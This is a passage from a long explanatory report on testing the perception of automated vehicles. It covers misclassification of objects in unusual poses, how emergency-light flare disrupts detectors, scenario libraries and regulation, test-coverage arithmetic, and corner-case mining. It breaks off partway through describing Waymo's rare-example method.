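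Retraining AlexNet on images it had misclassified helped mainly with the objects in those images. Its error rate on random poses of the 30 objects used in retraining fell from 99.67 to 6.7 per cent, but on seven other objects from the same classes it fell only from 99.81 to 89.2 per cent. The researchers thought that many more object models might help, but had no large collection to try. A developer who corrects an error with images of one fire engine should at least test the correction on a different fire engine.

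### Newer networks and people

These results no longer show what networks can do. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) found that very large networks trained on hundreds of millions or billions of images are quite robust to unusual poses. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024), the best of 37 networks, a version of EfficientNet, mislabelled 14.5 per cent of random poses. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 97 per cent, because the objects and the range of positions were different.

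Ollikka and colleagues had people and networks choose between two names for each of 147 images of 51 objects. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The networks included vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text.

| Viewer | Upright objects | Rotated objects |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
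| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

The researchers chose about half of the rotated images because EfficientNet mislabelled them, which biases the test against networks. On the other half, the five vision networks still averaged only 80 per cent accuracy, while people were almost always right.

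Gemini's score shows that neural networks don't have to fail at this task. However, Gemini chose between only two labels and had no strict time limit. A car's detector has to find the object and choose among all its labels within a fraction of a second. People with no time limit took two seconds on average, and a car at 65 miles an hour travels 58 metres in that time.

The networks tended to fail on the same images as each other, but people failed on different ones. All five vision networks labelled a rotated stretcher "matchstick", perhaps because its legs look like matchsticks, while most people recognised it from its overall structure even in 40 milliseconds. With so little time, people had trouble telling a jellyfish from a lampshade, but the networks could do it, probably by using fine detail. The researchers measured this difference in errors, but their explanations for it are speculative.

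An engineer who picks difficult test images by eye will pick those that are difficult for people and may leave out a scene that looks easy but that the network misclassifies. A driver supervising an assistance system has the same problem, because they can't tell from seeing a fire engine in plain view that the software is about to fail.

Both experiments used plain backgrounds to isolate the effect of pose. On the road, the surroundings can help a classifier or mislead it. Alcorn and colleagues cite earlier work in which classifiers could still label an image correctly after researchers had removed the object and left only the background. A network that relies on the background might recognise a fire engine outside a fire station but mislabel the same vehicle under a motorway bridge.

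Later vision-language models still struggle with orientation. *RotBench* (2025) reports that o3, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could usually tell when an image was upside down, but had difficulty identifying quarter turns. In *Seeing Isn't Orienting* (2026), performance was 30 per cent lower on tasks that involved rotating an object than on those that involved identifying a fixed pose. *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* (2026) found that the image-processing parts of four smaller models encoded orientation to within 3 degrees, although the complete models answered orientation questions badly. This suggests that models may have the information but not use it.

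Those tests measure whether a model can tell which way an object faces, and a model can name an object correctly and still fail them. *GestaltBench* (2026) comes closer to testing recognition because it measures whether models can combine local cues into a whole. On the same 60 items, GPT-5.5 scored 18 per cent and two people averaged 67 per cent. Two people are a very small comparison group, though, and the best model beat the human average on one family of tasks.

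Evidence from driving scenes is less detailed. *ScenePilot-4K* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) found that current vision-language models are competitive at describing driving scenes but have substantial limitations in geometry and planning. None of these tests isolates emergency scenes, but if the same limitations apply there, a model could correctly report that firefighters are attending a crash and still misjudge whether their fire engine blocks the lane.

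### Flashing lights in the dark

In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) studied emergency lights flashing at night, a far more common condition than an overturned fire engine. The Tesla crashes at emergency scenes prompted their work. They mounted emergency lights on ordinary cars and filmed them with the cameras of seven commercial driver-assistance products: a 2023 Tesla Model 3, a system from a manufacturer they don't name, and five dashcams. They then ran the video through four openly available detectors, YOLO, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN. They did not test the commercial products' own detection software.

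In one 30-second recording from the Tesla's camera, the emergency vehicle's lights were off for the first half and on for the second. With the lights off, the detectors' confidence that the vehicle was a car stayed above 0.9. With them on, it fluctuated and fell below 0.4 in YOLO, SSD and Faster R-CNN. SSD gave the most extreme frame that the researchers show a score of 0.03, compared with 0.98 for a frame with the lights off. With a threshold of 0.5, a detector misses the vehicle in such frames rather than mislabeling it.

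Flashing lights appear to defeat recognition by causing lens flare. Bright light scatters inside the lens and spreads over the image, which changes how the car's colours appear. With one set of lights, the software's confidence rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, the same frequency that a light sensor measured from the lights.

The size of the effect depended on the lights. The researchers tried 14 flash patterns, seven from a blue set of lights and seven from a red-and-blue set. With the blue set, Faster R-CNN detected the car with confidence above 0.9 in about 90 per cent of frames. With the red-and-blue set, its confidence was below 0.4 in about 20 per cent of frames. Colour alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because blue, yellow and red lights all destabilised the detector in a separate test. A detector that works with one fire service's lights may therefore fail with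 another's.

The dips remained when the researchers added three standard trackers to Faster R-CNN on one of the recordings, even though each dip lasts only part of a flash. A tracker relies on the detector's boxes, so it has little information when they are weak or missing. Suppose a car brakes only after detecting an obstacle in ten successive frames, at ten frames a second. At 1.3 flashes a second, each cycle lasts about 0.77 seconds. If at least one frame in every cycle falls below the threshold, the car never brakes, even though the software detects the obstacle most of the time.

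The researchers placed a phone camera five metres from a car and made ten recordings as daylight faded, with the flashing lights on and off. Confidence stayed high in good light even with the lights on, and in the dark with them off, but it became unstable when the car was dark and the lights were on. With the lights on, the lowest score from Faster R-CNN fell from 0.95 in the brightest conditions to 0.59 in darkness. That would still pass a threshold of 0.5, so the effect was milder here than with the Tesla's camera. Slower shutter speeds made the dips in confidence worse, and setting the camera to a higher light sensitivity made them smaller.

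These experiments show that flashing lights can disrupt common detectors, but they do not explain the Tesla crashes. Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's detector and warn that the actual causes may differ from what they found. Ben-Gurion University's *Emergency Vehicle Lights Can Screw Up a Car’s Automated Driving System*, a repost of a WIRED article on an earlier version of the work, quotes the researcher Ben Nassi: "I do not claim that I know why Teslas crash into emergency vehicles." The Culver City crash happened in the morning, so an effect that needs darkness probably did not cause it.

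Nassi argued that the lights were a likely cause because police cars, ambulances and fire engines all have them but differ in shape and size. That is reasonable, but emergency vehicles at a scene also have other things in common, such as standing still in a lane where traffic normally moves. NHTSA told the researchers that it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had "not responded appropriately" when emergency lights were flashing in their path. It did not name the systems or say that flare was the reason.

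The experiments also covered only short distances, from 3 to 30 metres. Faster R-CNN did best at 10 metres and worse at 3 and 30 metres. It remains unclear whether the lights would prevent detection at 100 metres or more, where braking has to begin. A fire engine might be easier to detect than a hatchback because it is larger, but it might also be harder to detect because it has more lights.

### What the proposed fix achieves

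Feldman and colleagues also built a remedy called Caracetamol. One network removes flare from each frame, and a retrained copy of the detector processes the cleaned image. The original detector processes the original frame, and the system combines both sets of detections. Because night images with active emergency lights were scarce, the researchers added artificial flashes to about 27,500 night-time driving images for training. They tested the system on real videos from YouTube.

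| Detector | Average confidence | Lowest confidence | Share of scores above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 → 0.71 | 0.18 → 0.59 | 51% → 100% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.21 → 0.45 | 71% → 95% |
| SSD | 0.49 → 0.56 | 0.20 → 0.23 | 47% → 56% |

Retraining with artificial flashes produced nearly all of the gain for Faster R-CNN, raising its average confidence to 0.80 on its own. Removing flare without retraining did not help that model. YOLOv3 needed both steps. The complete system with YOLOv3 took 20 to 26 milliseconds a frame on powerful graphics cards, fast enough for live video.

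The benefit of the fix depends on where the developer sets the detection threshold. After the fix, the share of YOLOv3's scores above 0.8 fell from 24 to 7 per cent, so a car with a threshold that high would do worse. The evaluation also reports the detector's confidence on real cars but not its false alarms, which could well increase because the system adds the retrained copy's boxes to the original detector's.

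Another approach is to detect the lights themselves. In *A 360° Multi-camera System for Blue Emergency Light Detection*, Vacalebri-Lloret, Banchero and colleagues (2026) argue that emergency vehicles can look different even in neighbouring towns, but that all of them in Europe use blue lights. Existing driving datasets lacked labelled examples, so the researchers labelled the lit lights in 3,049 images taken from online videos from six countries. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, their detector found 88 per cent of the groups of lights, and 95 per cent of its detections were correct. At 0.75, nearly every detection was correct, but the detector found only 61 per cent of the groups.

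In road tests, the detector worked at up to 70 metres. A car at 65 miles an hour needs only about 10 metres less than that to stop, so it has roughly a third of a second before it must brake. The researchers designed the system to warn drivers of approaching emergency vehicles, and its range is more useful in a city than on a motorway. It would also need new training data for places where fire engines flash red, and it cannot help with a parked fire engine whose lights are off.

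### Why conditions need testing together

Testing darkness and flashing lights separately would have missed the effect that Feldman and colleagues found. The following invented miss rates have the same pattern as their results:

| | Lights off | Lights flashing |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 1% | 1% |
| Night | 1% | 30% |

The software misses 1 per cent of vehicles in a test on ordinary traffic at night, and 1 per cent in a test on emergency vehicles by day. A tester who adds the two effects would expect no problem with flashing lights at night. A realistic mixture of night images could also hide the problem. If one vehicle in 200 has flashing lights and the software misses 30 per cent of those, the overall miss rate at night is 0.995 × 1 + 0.005 × 30, or about 1.1 per cent.

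That combination is rare in ordinary traffic but normal for a fire engine working at a night-time scene. The relevant error rate there is therefore close to 30 per cent.

Pose can interact with other conditions too. In Alcorn and colleagues' experiment, Inception-v3 correctly labelled about 83 per cent of upright objects as they turned around their vertical axis. When the researchers started from random poses that the network had labelled correctly and changed only that angle, it failed 69 per cent of the time for a typical object. Distance and position also differed between the two tests, so tilt may explain only part of the gap. Feldman and colleagues likewise found that, with the lights on, confidence varied more at some viewing angles than at others.

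A condition can also look harmless because accuracy is already low. Alcorn and colleagues found that accuracy for a typical object differed by at most 2.29 percentage points between their three lighting conditions. But median accuracy was only about 3 per cent, so lighting could hardly reduce it further. Lighting might still matter for a network that recognises objects in most poses.

Public datasets often cover difficult viewing conditions one at a time. The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) describes separate datasets for night driving and for traffic signs in sun glare.

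Matched images make it easier to measure how conditions such as darkness and flashing lights interact. *DarkDriving* (2026) provides 9,538 pairs of aligned day and night images from a closed test field, so a researcher can compare a detector's output on the same scene in both conditions. To test flashing lights as well, a developer would film the same fire engine from the same position four times, with its lights off and on, by day and by night. Covering three poses at each of three distances would take 36 recordings, and adding smoke, rain and different fire engines would multiply that number again.

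## Scenario libraries and what they leave out

Testing combinations of pose, light and weather soon takes more recordings than anyone can plan by hand. Developers and regulators therefore keep scenario libraries, catalogues of driving situations to use as test cases. Engineers can use a library to check which situations the software has already faced. But a library contains only situations that somebody imagined, recorded or learned about from a crash, so it may leave out the one in which the software labels a fire engine "bridge".

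### One fire engine at three levels of detail

Engineers write scenarios at three levels. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, a logical scenario gives a range for each quantity, and a concrete scenario picks one value from each range.

| | Functional | Logical | Concrete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire engine's position | Diagonally across the car's lane | 20 to 70 degrees to the lane | 45 degrees |
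| Car's speed | Motorway speed | 40 to 75 miles an hour | 65 miles an hour |
| Distance at which the fire engine comes into view | Some way ahead | 50 to 200 metres | 150 metres |
| Emergency lights | Flashing | 1 to 4 flashes a second | 1.3 flashes a second |
| Street lighting | Night | 0 to 20 lux | 1 lux |

A tester can run only concrete scenarios, and one logical scenario contains many of them. Varying the angle in steps of 10 degrees, the speed in steps of 5 miles an hour and the distance in steps of 10 metres gives 6 × 8 × 16 = 768 concrete scenarios, even if the lights stay the same.

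Testers give a simulator each scenario as a file. ASAM, an industry standards body, publishes a file format called OpenSCENARIO that records what each road user does and when, so that different simulators can run the same scenario. Recent versions can mark a vehicle as belonging to the fire service and switch on its flashing lights. But the fire engine's appearance comes from whatever 3D model the simulator loads, so two simulators running the same file can present the detector with different-looking fire engines.

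A test also needs a criterion for passing. If the car only has to stop in time, software that labels the fire engine "truck" passes, which is reasonable for a parked fire engine. But software that labels it "bridge" also passes if the car happens to stop for something else, such as a traffic cone. To find that error, the tester has to check the label as well as whether the car stopped.

### Where the scenarios come from

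Crash records are the oldest source of scenarios. According to DGITM's *Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (2024), a methodological paper from the French transport ministry, NHTSA derived about 50 functional scenarios in 2018 from a 2007 analysis of typical events just before American crashes. Such records are good evidence of human error, but people who can see a fire engine rarely mistake it for a bridge, so a library built from human crashes is unlikely to include that mistake.

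Experts can add situations that have not yet caused a crash. In September 2024 DGITM brought together officials and technical organisations to write functional scenarios in seven families, including driving-test manoeuvres, conflicts at intersections and situations that call for extra caution. Their lists went beyond those already published. This is encouraging for the method, but it also means the published lists had gaps that a single seminar could find.

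Recorded driving is the third source, and large national projects rely on it heavily. PEGASUS, a German project that began in 2016, developed methods for turning recorded motorway driving into logical scenarios. Japan's SAKURA project is building a database meant to quantify which situations a developer should reasonably foresee. In Britain, Warwick University owns Safety Pool, a national scenario database, and DGITM reports that the UK favours an international one.

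ISO 34502, an international standard, sets out how to use test scenarios to evaluate safety during development. BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems* gives the standard's scope as limited-access highways. That includes a fire engine on a motorway but not an ambulance at a city junction.

For a more specialised collection, Waymo spent a day in Chandler, Arizona, in 2017, working with the local police and fire departments to record fire engines, ambulances, police motorcycles and unmarked police vehicles. Korosec (2017) reported in *Why Google’s Self-Driving Minivans Spent the Day With Fire Trucks* that the company wanted a "library of sights and sounds", and that its minivans collected data at various speeds, distances and angles, and in various lighting conditions.

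These are the conditions that matter for recognition, and staging them gave Waymo examples that its cars might have taken months to encounter by chance. But one day in one town can include only a few individual vehicles. Waymo also intended to train the software on the recordings, which makes them weaker as test cases.

### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448, the standard for the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. It sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them. The examples below are invented.

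| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A fire engine across the lane in daylight, for which the car stops in every test | A fire engine flashing red and blue at night, which the detector often misses in tests |
| Unknown | A yellow airport fire engine that nobody has tested and the software would recognise | A fire engine half under a motorway bridge, which nobody has tested and the software would label "bridge" |

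The developer has to shrink both hazardous groups. For a known hazard, the developer can change the software or stop the car from operating in the conditions where the hazard occurs. An unknown hazard first has to be found, through analysis, testing or a failure on the road. Since no developer can find every unknown hazard, the standard requires evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

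The standard's term for the underlying weakness is "functional insufficiency", which NHTSA's head also used in his July letter. The insufficiency can be in the specification or in performance. A specification that doesn't require the detector to tell fire engines from other trucks is insufficient even if the detector meets it. A detector that should recognise fire engines but fails when lights flare in the lens has a performance insufficiency, and the flare is the triggering condition. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), on the approval of driverless vehicles, uses the same concept and gives false and missed detections as examples.

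"Known" here means known to the developer. If one company discovers that its detector fails on half-hidden fire engines, every other company may still be unaware of the scenario. That is the best argument for shared databases such as Safety Pool, although a scenario that causes one company's detector to fail may cause no problem for another's.

### What the rules require

In June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for automated driving, in two texts. One is a global technical regulation, which countries put into effect through their own law. The other is a UN Regulation for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, and it is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave those countries six months to object, and the UN Regulation fails only if more than one-fifth of them do.

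UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a summary of the global regulation, lists virtual, track and real-world tests among the regulation's requirements, along with a documented safety case and monitoring after release. Manufacturers must also show that their test environments, including virtual ones, are credible (UN News, 2026).

Discussion was still under way in April on how an approval authority should judge whether a manufacturer has tested enough scenarios. The European Commission's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed considering four things: the operating environment, the competencies the car needs, the types of scenario and compliance with traffic rules. A footnote noted that none of them alone could document coverage robustly. SAE's *ADS* (2026) proposed letting the authority point out situations missing from the manufacturer's evidence and ask for more tests. The European Commission's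 *ADS* (2026) proposed that assessors choose their own confirmatory tests based on the system's design and the claims in its safety case. Under such proposals, an assessor who had read about flashing lights and lens flare could ask for a test with a fire engine at night.

The EU's binding 2022 regulation on driverless vehicles distinguishes nominal scenarios (ordinary traffic), failure scenarios (a component breaks) and critical scenarios, which include "unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability of occurrence". DGITM describes a minimum set of about ten scenarios, which the manufacturer must supplement with a method for generating others.

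In March 2026 the EU added a fixed list of test scenarios for cars that park themselves. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* requires tests with a small object in eight kinds of location, such as behind a curve or just past the top of a ramp, where these apply to the car park. The approval authority sets the pass criteria and can require more scenarios. A short list is easier to justify for car parks than for motorways because these cars may not exceed 30 kilometres an hour.

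China is preparing a mandatory national standard. 王 (2026), in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*, reported in June that the standard had been drafted, was going through approval, and would introduce standardised test scenarios. On the same day, Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) described the ministry as still accelerating work on the standards, so it is unclear how close they were to completion.

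The US voted for the global regulation but has no performance standard of its own for automated driving. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) dates the start of work on one to March 2026 and notes that any standard must be practicable and use objective test procedures. The need for objectivity favours a published list of repeatable tests, but a developer can tune its software to pass them.

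DGITM sensibly proposes that handling every listed scenario safely should not count as proof that a car is safe. But if a manufacturer has overlooked a listed scenario that its car could meet, the regulator has good reason to suspect that it has overlooked others. Testers can draw each scenario's concrete values at random to make it harder to tune the software to the tests.

### Covering 115,200 cases

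Suppose a developer describes encounters with a parked emergency vehicle using six factors: 8 types of vehicle, 12 headings, 6 light patterns (including "off"), 5 kinds of weather, 4 times of day and 10 ways in which other objects partly hide the vehicle. The number of combinations is

8 × 12 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 10 = 115,200

Testers need far fewer tests to cover every pair of values than to cover every full combination. Six factors form 15 pairs, so each test covers 15 pairs of values. The two largest factors have 12 and 10 values, so covering every pair takes at least 12 × 10, or 120, tests. The same reasoning gives the minimum for larger groups. The last column assumes that track tests take ten minutes each and run around the clock, with no waiting for rain or nightfall.

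| What the tests cover | Minimum number of tests | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Every single value | 12 | 2 hours |
| Every pair of values | 120 | 20 hours |
| Every set of three | 960 | 7 days |
| Every set of four | 5,760 | 40 days |
| Every set of five | 28,800 | 200 days |
| Every full combination | 115,200 | 800 days |

Pairwise testing is popular because most faults in ordinary software depend on only one or two conditions. It would include the combination of flashing lights and darkness that Feldman and colleagues found. However, it can miss a failure that needs three conditions, such as one that occurs only when a fire engine stands at one particular angle, at night, with one particular light pattern. Those three factors have 12 × 4 × 6, or 288, combinations. A set of 120 tests leaves at least 168 of them untested, and the one that causes the failure may well be among those.

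Even when the tests include a combination, they may not reveal that the software fails on it. In 120 tests, each pairing of a light pattern with a time of day appears about five times. If the software misses 30 per cent of vehicles under one such pairing, and the misses are independent, it has a 17 per cent chance (0.7⁵) of detecting all five. Testing each of the 115,200 combinations once wouldn't solve this, because by the calculation behind the rule of three, one test without a miss shows only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate for that combination is at most 95 per cent.

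The grid also contains only the factors somebody chose. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman gives an example made of ordinary parts. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the fixed pole of a stop sign, the car should stop, let the pedestrian cross if they mean to, and go. If a road worker is holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round. A library could include pedestrians, poles and stop signs in every weather and still have no entry for whether the pole is fixed to the ground. Likewise, the six factors above don't include what is behind the fire engine. If the detector misclassifies the fire engine as a bridge only when there is a real bridge behind it, a developer could run all 115,200 cases without seeing the error.

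### Why libraries describe motion better than appearance

Most scenario libraries exist to test whether a car avoids collisions, so they start with how the vehicles move. For scenarios with an imminent risk of collision, DGITM recommends starting with the manoeuvres of the car and other road users, and adding visibility and road layout later because they depend more on where a particular car operates. Its list includes "Driving in a standard section with a vehicle stopped in the lane", where the vehicle could be a hatchback or a fire engine. The difference hardly matters for a planner that already has a correct object list.

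The Culver City crash fits this pattern. The vehicles moved as they do in a cut-out test, in which the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a stationary vehicle. Euro NCAP ran such a test in 2018. A developer could pass it with an ordinary car as the obstacle and still not learn how the software responds to a fire engine parked diagonally.

The EU's parking rules also define obstacles mainly by size and movement. They distinguish permanent, static and dynamic objects. The test object in the eight locations is the smallest pedestrian or other vulnerable road user that the system can detect, as specified by the manufacturer. The listed steps cover the object's position but not its colour or lighting, although the authority may add conditions.

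Recorded driving can also lose the appearance of objects when a library saves space by discarding the camera images and keeping only each drive's object list, with positions, speeds and labels. If the software in the recording car labelled a fire engine "bridge", the library stores that label. A search for fire engines will miss the scene, and anyone replaying it can't discover the mistake without the images.

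DGITM suggests that manufacturers identify the most extreme scenarios in each family, on the assumption that a system that handles those will handle the milder ones. This works fairly well for motion, since a car that can stop from 75 miles an hour can stop from 50, but recognizing a vehicle by its appearance does not reliably get harder from one end of a range to the other. In the flashing-light experiments, one detector did worse at both the shortest and the longest distance than in between. Under other conditions, a detector could fail in the middle of the range, and a tester who checked only the two ends would miss it.

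Scenario libraries can avoid these gaps. ISO 34502 treats limits of perception as a source of hazards, alongside traffic and vehicle control, and DGITM describes the Japanese scenarios as starting from possible failures to detect a target. DGITM also makes an exception for scenarios in which the right response is caution, giving priority to the scene almost regardless of what each road user is doing. A smoke-filled street with firefighters, like the one the Zoox taxi entered, belongs in that group.

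### Estimating how much lies outside the library

A developer can't list the kinds of scene that are missing from its library, but it can estimate how often its cars will meet one. The probability that the next encounter is of a kind not yet seen is called the missing mass. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good devised a simple way to estimate it during their codebreaking work in the Second World War:

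missing mass ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of scenes recorded

Suppose a fleet has recorded 2,000 scenes with emergency vehicles, and 30 kinds of scene appear exactly once. By the Good-Turing estimate, the chance that the next such scene will be of a kind not yet recorded is about 30/2,000, or 1.5 per cent.

This works because the next scene on the road should be of a new kind about as often as a scene picked at random from the collection is the only one of its kind. That is true of 30 of the 2,000 scenes, so the estimated rate is 1.5 per cent. If another ten kinds appear exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.8 to 2.2 per cent.

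If 1.5 per cent of encounters are unfamiliar scenes, a large fleet with the 50 encounters a week assumed earlier would meet about three such scenes every four weeks. Even if the software never failed on familiar kinds of scene, it could fail in at most 6.7 per cent of the unfamiliar ones, which nobody had tested, to stay below one error in 1,000 encounters overall.

The estimate rests on three assumptions, and each can fail in practice:

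- **The scenes are independent.** If two taxis record every fire, no kind appears exactly once, and the estimate falls to zero even though the fleet has learned nothing more about the world. The developer should count each incident once.
- **The world stays the same.** Scenes from Phoenix don't give the missing mass for Madrid, or for Phoenix after its fire department buys new vehicles.
- **People agree on what counts as a kind.** If "emergency vehicle on a road" is a single kind, nothing is missing. If every difference in angle and shadow makes a new kind, all 2,000 scenes are unique and the estimate is 100 per cent. The developer has to fix the definitions before counting.

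The scenes must also be a fair sample of what the cars encounter on the road. Scenarios written by experts are not a fair sample, and neither is a day of staged recordings like Waymo's. A fleet that saves a scene only when its software reports an emergency vehicle will leave out the fire engines that the software labels as something else, such as "bridge".

Even when the assumptions hold, the estimate does not indicate how serious the missing scenes are. The missing 1.5 per cent could be harmless oddities, such as a fire engine in a parade, or it could include the scene that leads to a fatal crash. The estimate also does not show how many kinds of scene are missing. It would be the same for about 150 unseen kinds, each occurring once in 10,000 scenes, as for 15,000 kinds, each occurring once in a million.

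Those two worlds look almost the same after 2,000 scenes, but after 20,000 the missing mass would have fallen to about 0.25 per cent in the first and only to 1.47 per cent in the second.

### Koopman's heavy tail

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, has argued since at least 2018 that real roads may resemble the second of two cases he compares (Koopman, 2018). In both cases, a car meets an unsafe "surprise" once every million miles, and the developer tests for a billion miles and fixes everything it finds.

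| | Few surprises | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Different surprises | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between appearances of each one | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Share found in a billion miles | Practically all | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | Very many, if every fix works | 1.01 million |

In the first case, each surprise appears about ten times, so the developer is almost certain to find all 100. In the second, the test also produces about 1,000 surprises, but nearly all of them are different. Fixing every one the developer saw removes only about 1,000 out of 100,000, which lowers the rate by about 1 per cent. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), which introduces Koopman's position paper, concludes that such a distribution could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving the car and fixing each failure.

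The arithmetic is right, but the numbers are illustrative, and Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on one of the 2018 slides. The conclusion depends on how many kinds of surprise there are and how many each fix removes. The calculation assumes that each fix removes only one of the 100,000. If each fix removed ten, with no overlap, the billion-mile test would raise the distance between surprises to 1.11 million miles. If each removed 100, the test could in principle eliminate all of them.

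Some developers are counting on their software to generalise well to unfamiliar situations. Ed Olson, who runs the driverless-car company May Mobility, told Tech Brew that trying to collect every edge case "doesn't work very well" because there are so many rare situations that cars always meet new ones. He thinks cars should instead learn how the world and the people in it behave, and reason about what they have never seen, as a newly licensed 16-year-old can. He expects this to take much less data than memorising cases.

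Olson and Koopman agree that collecting cases one by one will not work. They disagree about whether software can already handle the cases that nobody has collected. Koopman writes that machine learning has no common sense and that enough progress on rare cases is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all. Koopman also doubts that retraining reliably fixes even the cases developers know about, citing a WIRED report on a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. Koopman suggests that unwanted behavior is hard to remove from an end-to-end network once the network has learned it, but this explanation is speculative.

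The evidence on recognition so far supports parts of both positions. Alcorn and colleagues found that retraining AlexNet on unusual poses did little to improve its recognition of other objects from the same classes, but AlexNet was already an old network when they tested it. Gemini did well on rotated objects in the test by Ollikka and colleagues, which is closer to the broad ability Olson has in mind, though its error rate was still far above one in 1,000.

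Better reasoning also helps only if it has access to the evidence. Olson considers perceptual edge cases easier than those involving human behaviour, and says that general-purpose vision algorithms "do a pretty good job" with them. But if a separate detector has labelled a fire engine a "bridge", a planner that receives only the object list cannot check that label against the image. A system that also receives the image might detect the error from the vehicle's wheels.

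For the foreseeable future, Koopman proposes having people help remotely, as driverless services already do. The car must then detect when it needs help, but Koopman points out that networks tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. If the software labels a fire engine "bridge" with a score of 0.91, the score gives no indication that help is needed. Even if the car did request help, a remote assistant may need tens of seconds to understand a scene, and the car in the motorway example reaches the fire engine in five seconds.

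A developer can partly measure generalisation by withholding every recording of one kind of scene from training, such as fire engines half hidden by smoke, and then testing the trained network on those recordings. Repeating this for many kinds of scene gives an average failure rate on unfamiliar scenes. If that rate were 20 per cent and the missing mass 1.5 per cent, unfamiliar scenes would cause about three errors per 1,000 encounters, which is three times the target even without any errors on familiar scenes. The true figure could be higher, because the developer can withhold only the kinds of scene it has already found, and the others may be stranger.

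## Searching for corner cases in recorded and simulated data

Some of those stranger scenes may already be in a developer's recordings. If a fleet drives 4 million miles a week at an average of 25 miles an hour, and one camera on each car takes ten images a second, the fleet records nearly 6 billion images a week. Nobody can look through them all, so developers use software to pick out corner cases, which are rare objects, conditions or combinations of conditions on which perception is likely to fail. Engineers call this corner-case mining. People label the selected recordings, and the developer trains or tests the detector on them. Developers can also create corner cases by altering recordings or generating new images.

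### What the software can look for

Low confidence is the easiest sign of a corner case to use, because the detector already gives every box a score. A search for scores between 0.3 and 0.6 would find a correctly labelled fire engine with a score of 0.42 and many of the vehicles with flashing lights that Feldman and colleagues filmed at night. It would miss a fire engine mislabelled "bridge" with a score of 0.91.

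Mining software can also look for disagreement between sensors, or between several detectors that process the same data. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) describes short programs that check a network's output for signs of error. One compares the boxes from a lidar detector with those from a camera detector. The researchers checked 50 of its alarms on nuScenes data, and 49 identified real errors.

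Whether such a check catches the "bridge" label depends on which classes the camera's list includes. Kang and colleagues' sample code raises an alarm when a lidar box overlaps no camera box. If the camera's list includes every class, the box labelled "bridge" overlaps the lidar box around the fire engine, and the code raises no alarm. In the researchers' own test, both detectors reported only vehicles. With that setup, the camera's list would have no box at the fire engine's position, so the check would raise an alarm.

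Labels that change over time are another sign of error. Kang and colleagues also wrote a check for vehicles that vanish from a video and reappear a moment later, and 48 of the 50 alarms they examined were real errors. A similar check on labels would catch a fire engine that the detector labels "truck" in some frames and "bridge" in others, but not one labelled "bridge" in every frame. Uber's software kept changing its label for the pedestrian in Tempe in a similar way. The researchers could not use their check on nuScenes because two labelled frames a second were too few.

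These checks can find errors that a search for low confidence would miss. In video from a street camera, some of the errors had confidence scores around the 94th percentile of all boxes. On the same video, a detector trained on examples chosen with the help of the checks reached a target score with 40 per cent fewer labels than one trained on random or low-confidence examples.

Software can also search for objects with unusual features. A detector represents each object as a long list of numbers, called features, and objects it treats as alike have similar numbers. A fire engine standing diagonally across a lane may have features unlike those of any other vehicle, even if its confidence score is high. The search will miss the fire engine if the detector gives it nearly the same features as a bridge.

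A driver's intervention can point to a misclassification without relying on the detector. If the driver brakes hard for a fire engine that the software has ignored, the log shows a sudden takeover. But drivers also take over for many other reasons, and a careful driver may brake before the software would have had to. A mislabelled fire engine in the next lane may cause no intervention, and a driverless car has no driver to intervene. Developers can partly address these problems by running the software without letting it control the car while a person drives, and saving the moments when it would have acted differently from the driver.

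Finally, an engineer can search for a particular object, such as a fire engine, by typing its name or supplying a few photographs of one. A separate network then ranks the recorded images by how well they match. This works even if the car's own detector failed to recognise the object, so the engineer can compare the results with the labels the detector gave at the time. An image that ranks high for "fire engine" but that the detector did not label as containing an emergency vehicle is a good candidate for the "bridge" error. However, this method finds only the kinds of object that someone thinks to search for.

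### Waymo's Rare Example Mining

*Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-documented search for unusual features, which Waymo carried out to find rare objects within a common class. The class "vehicle" contains hatchbacks, flatbed trailers and fire engines, and if nobody has labelled these separately, a developer can't find the rare ones by counting labels.

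They used Waymo's public dataset of 1,150 driving scenes, each 20 seconds long. They kept the labels for a tenth of the training data and hid the rest, to imitate a fleet with far more recordings than it can label. The method then had five steps:

1. Train a lidar detector on the labelled tenth.
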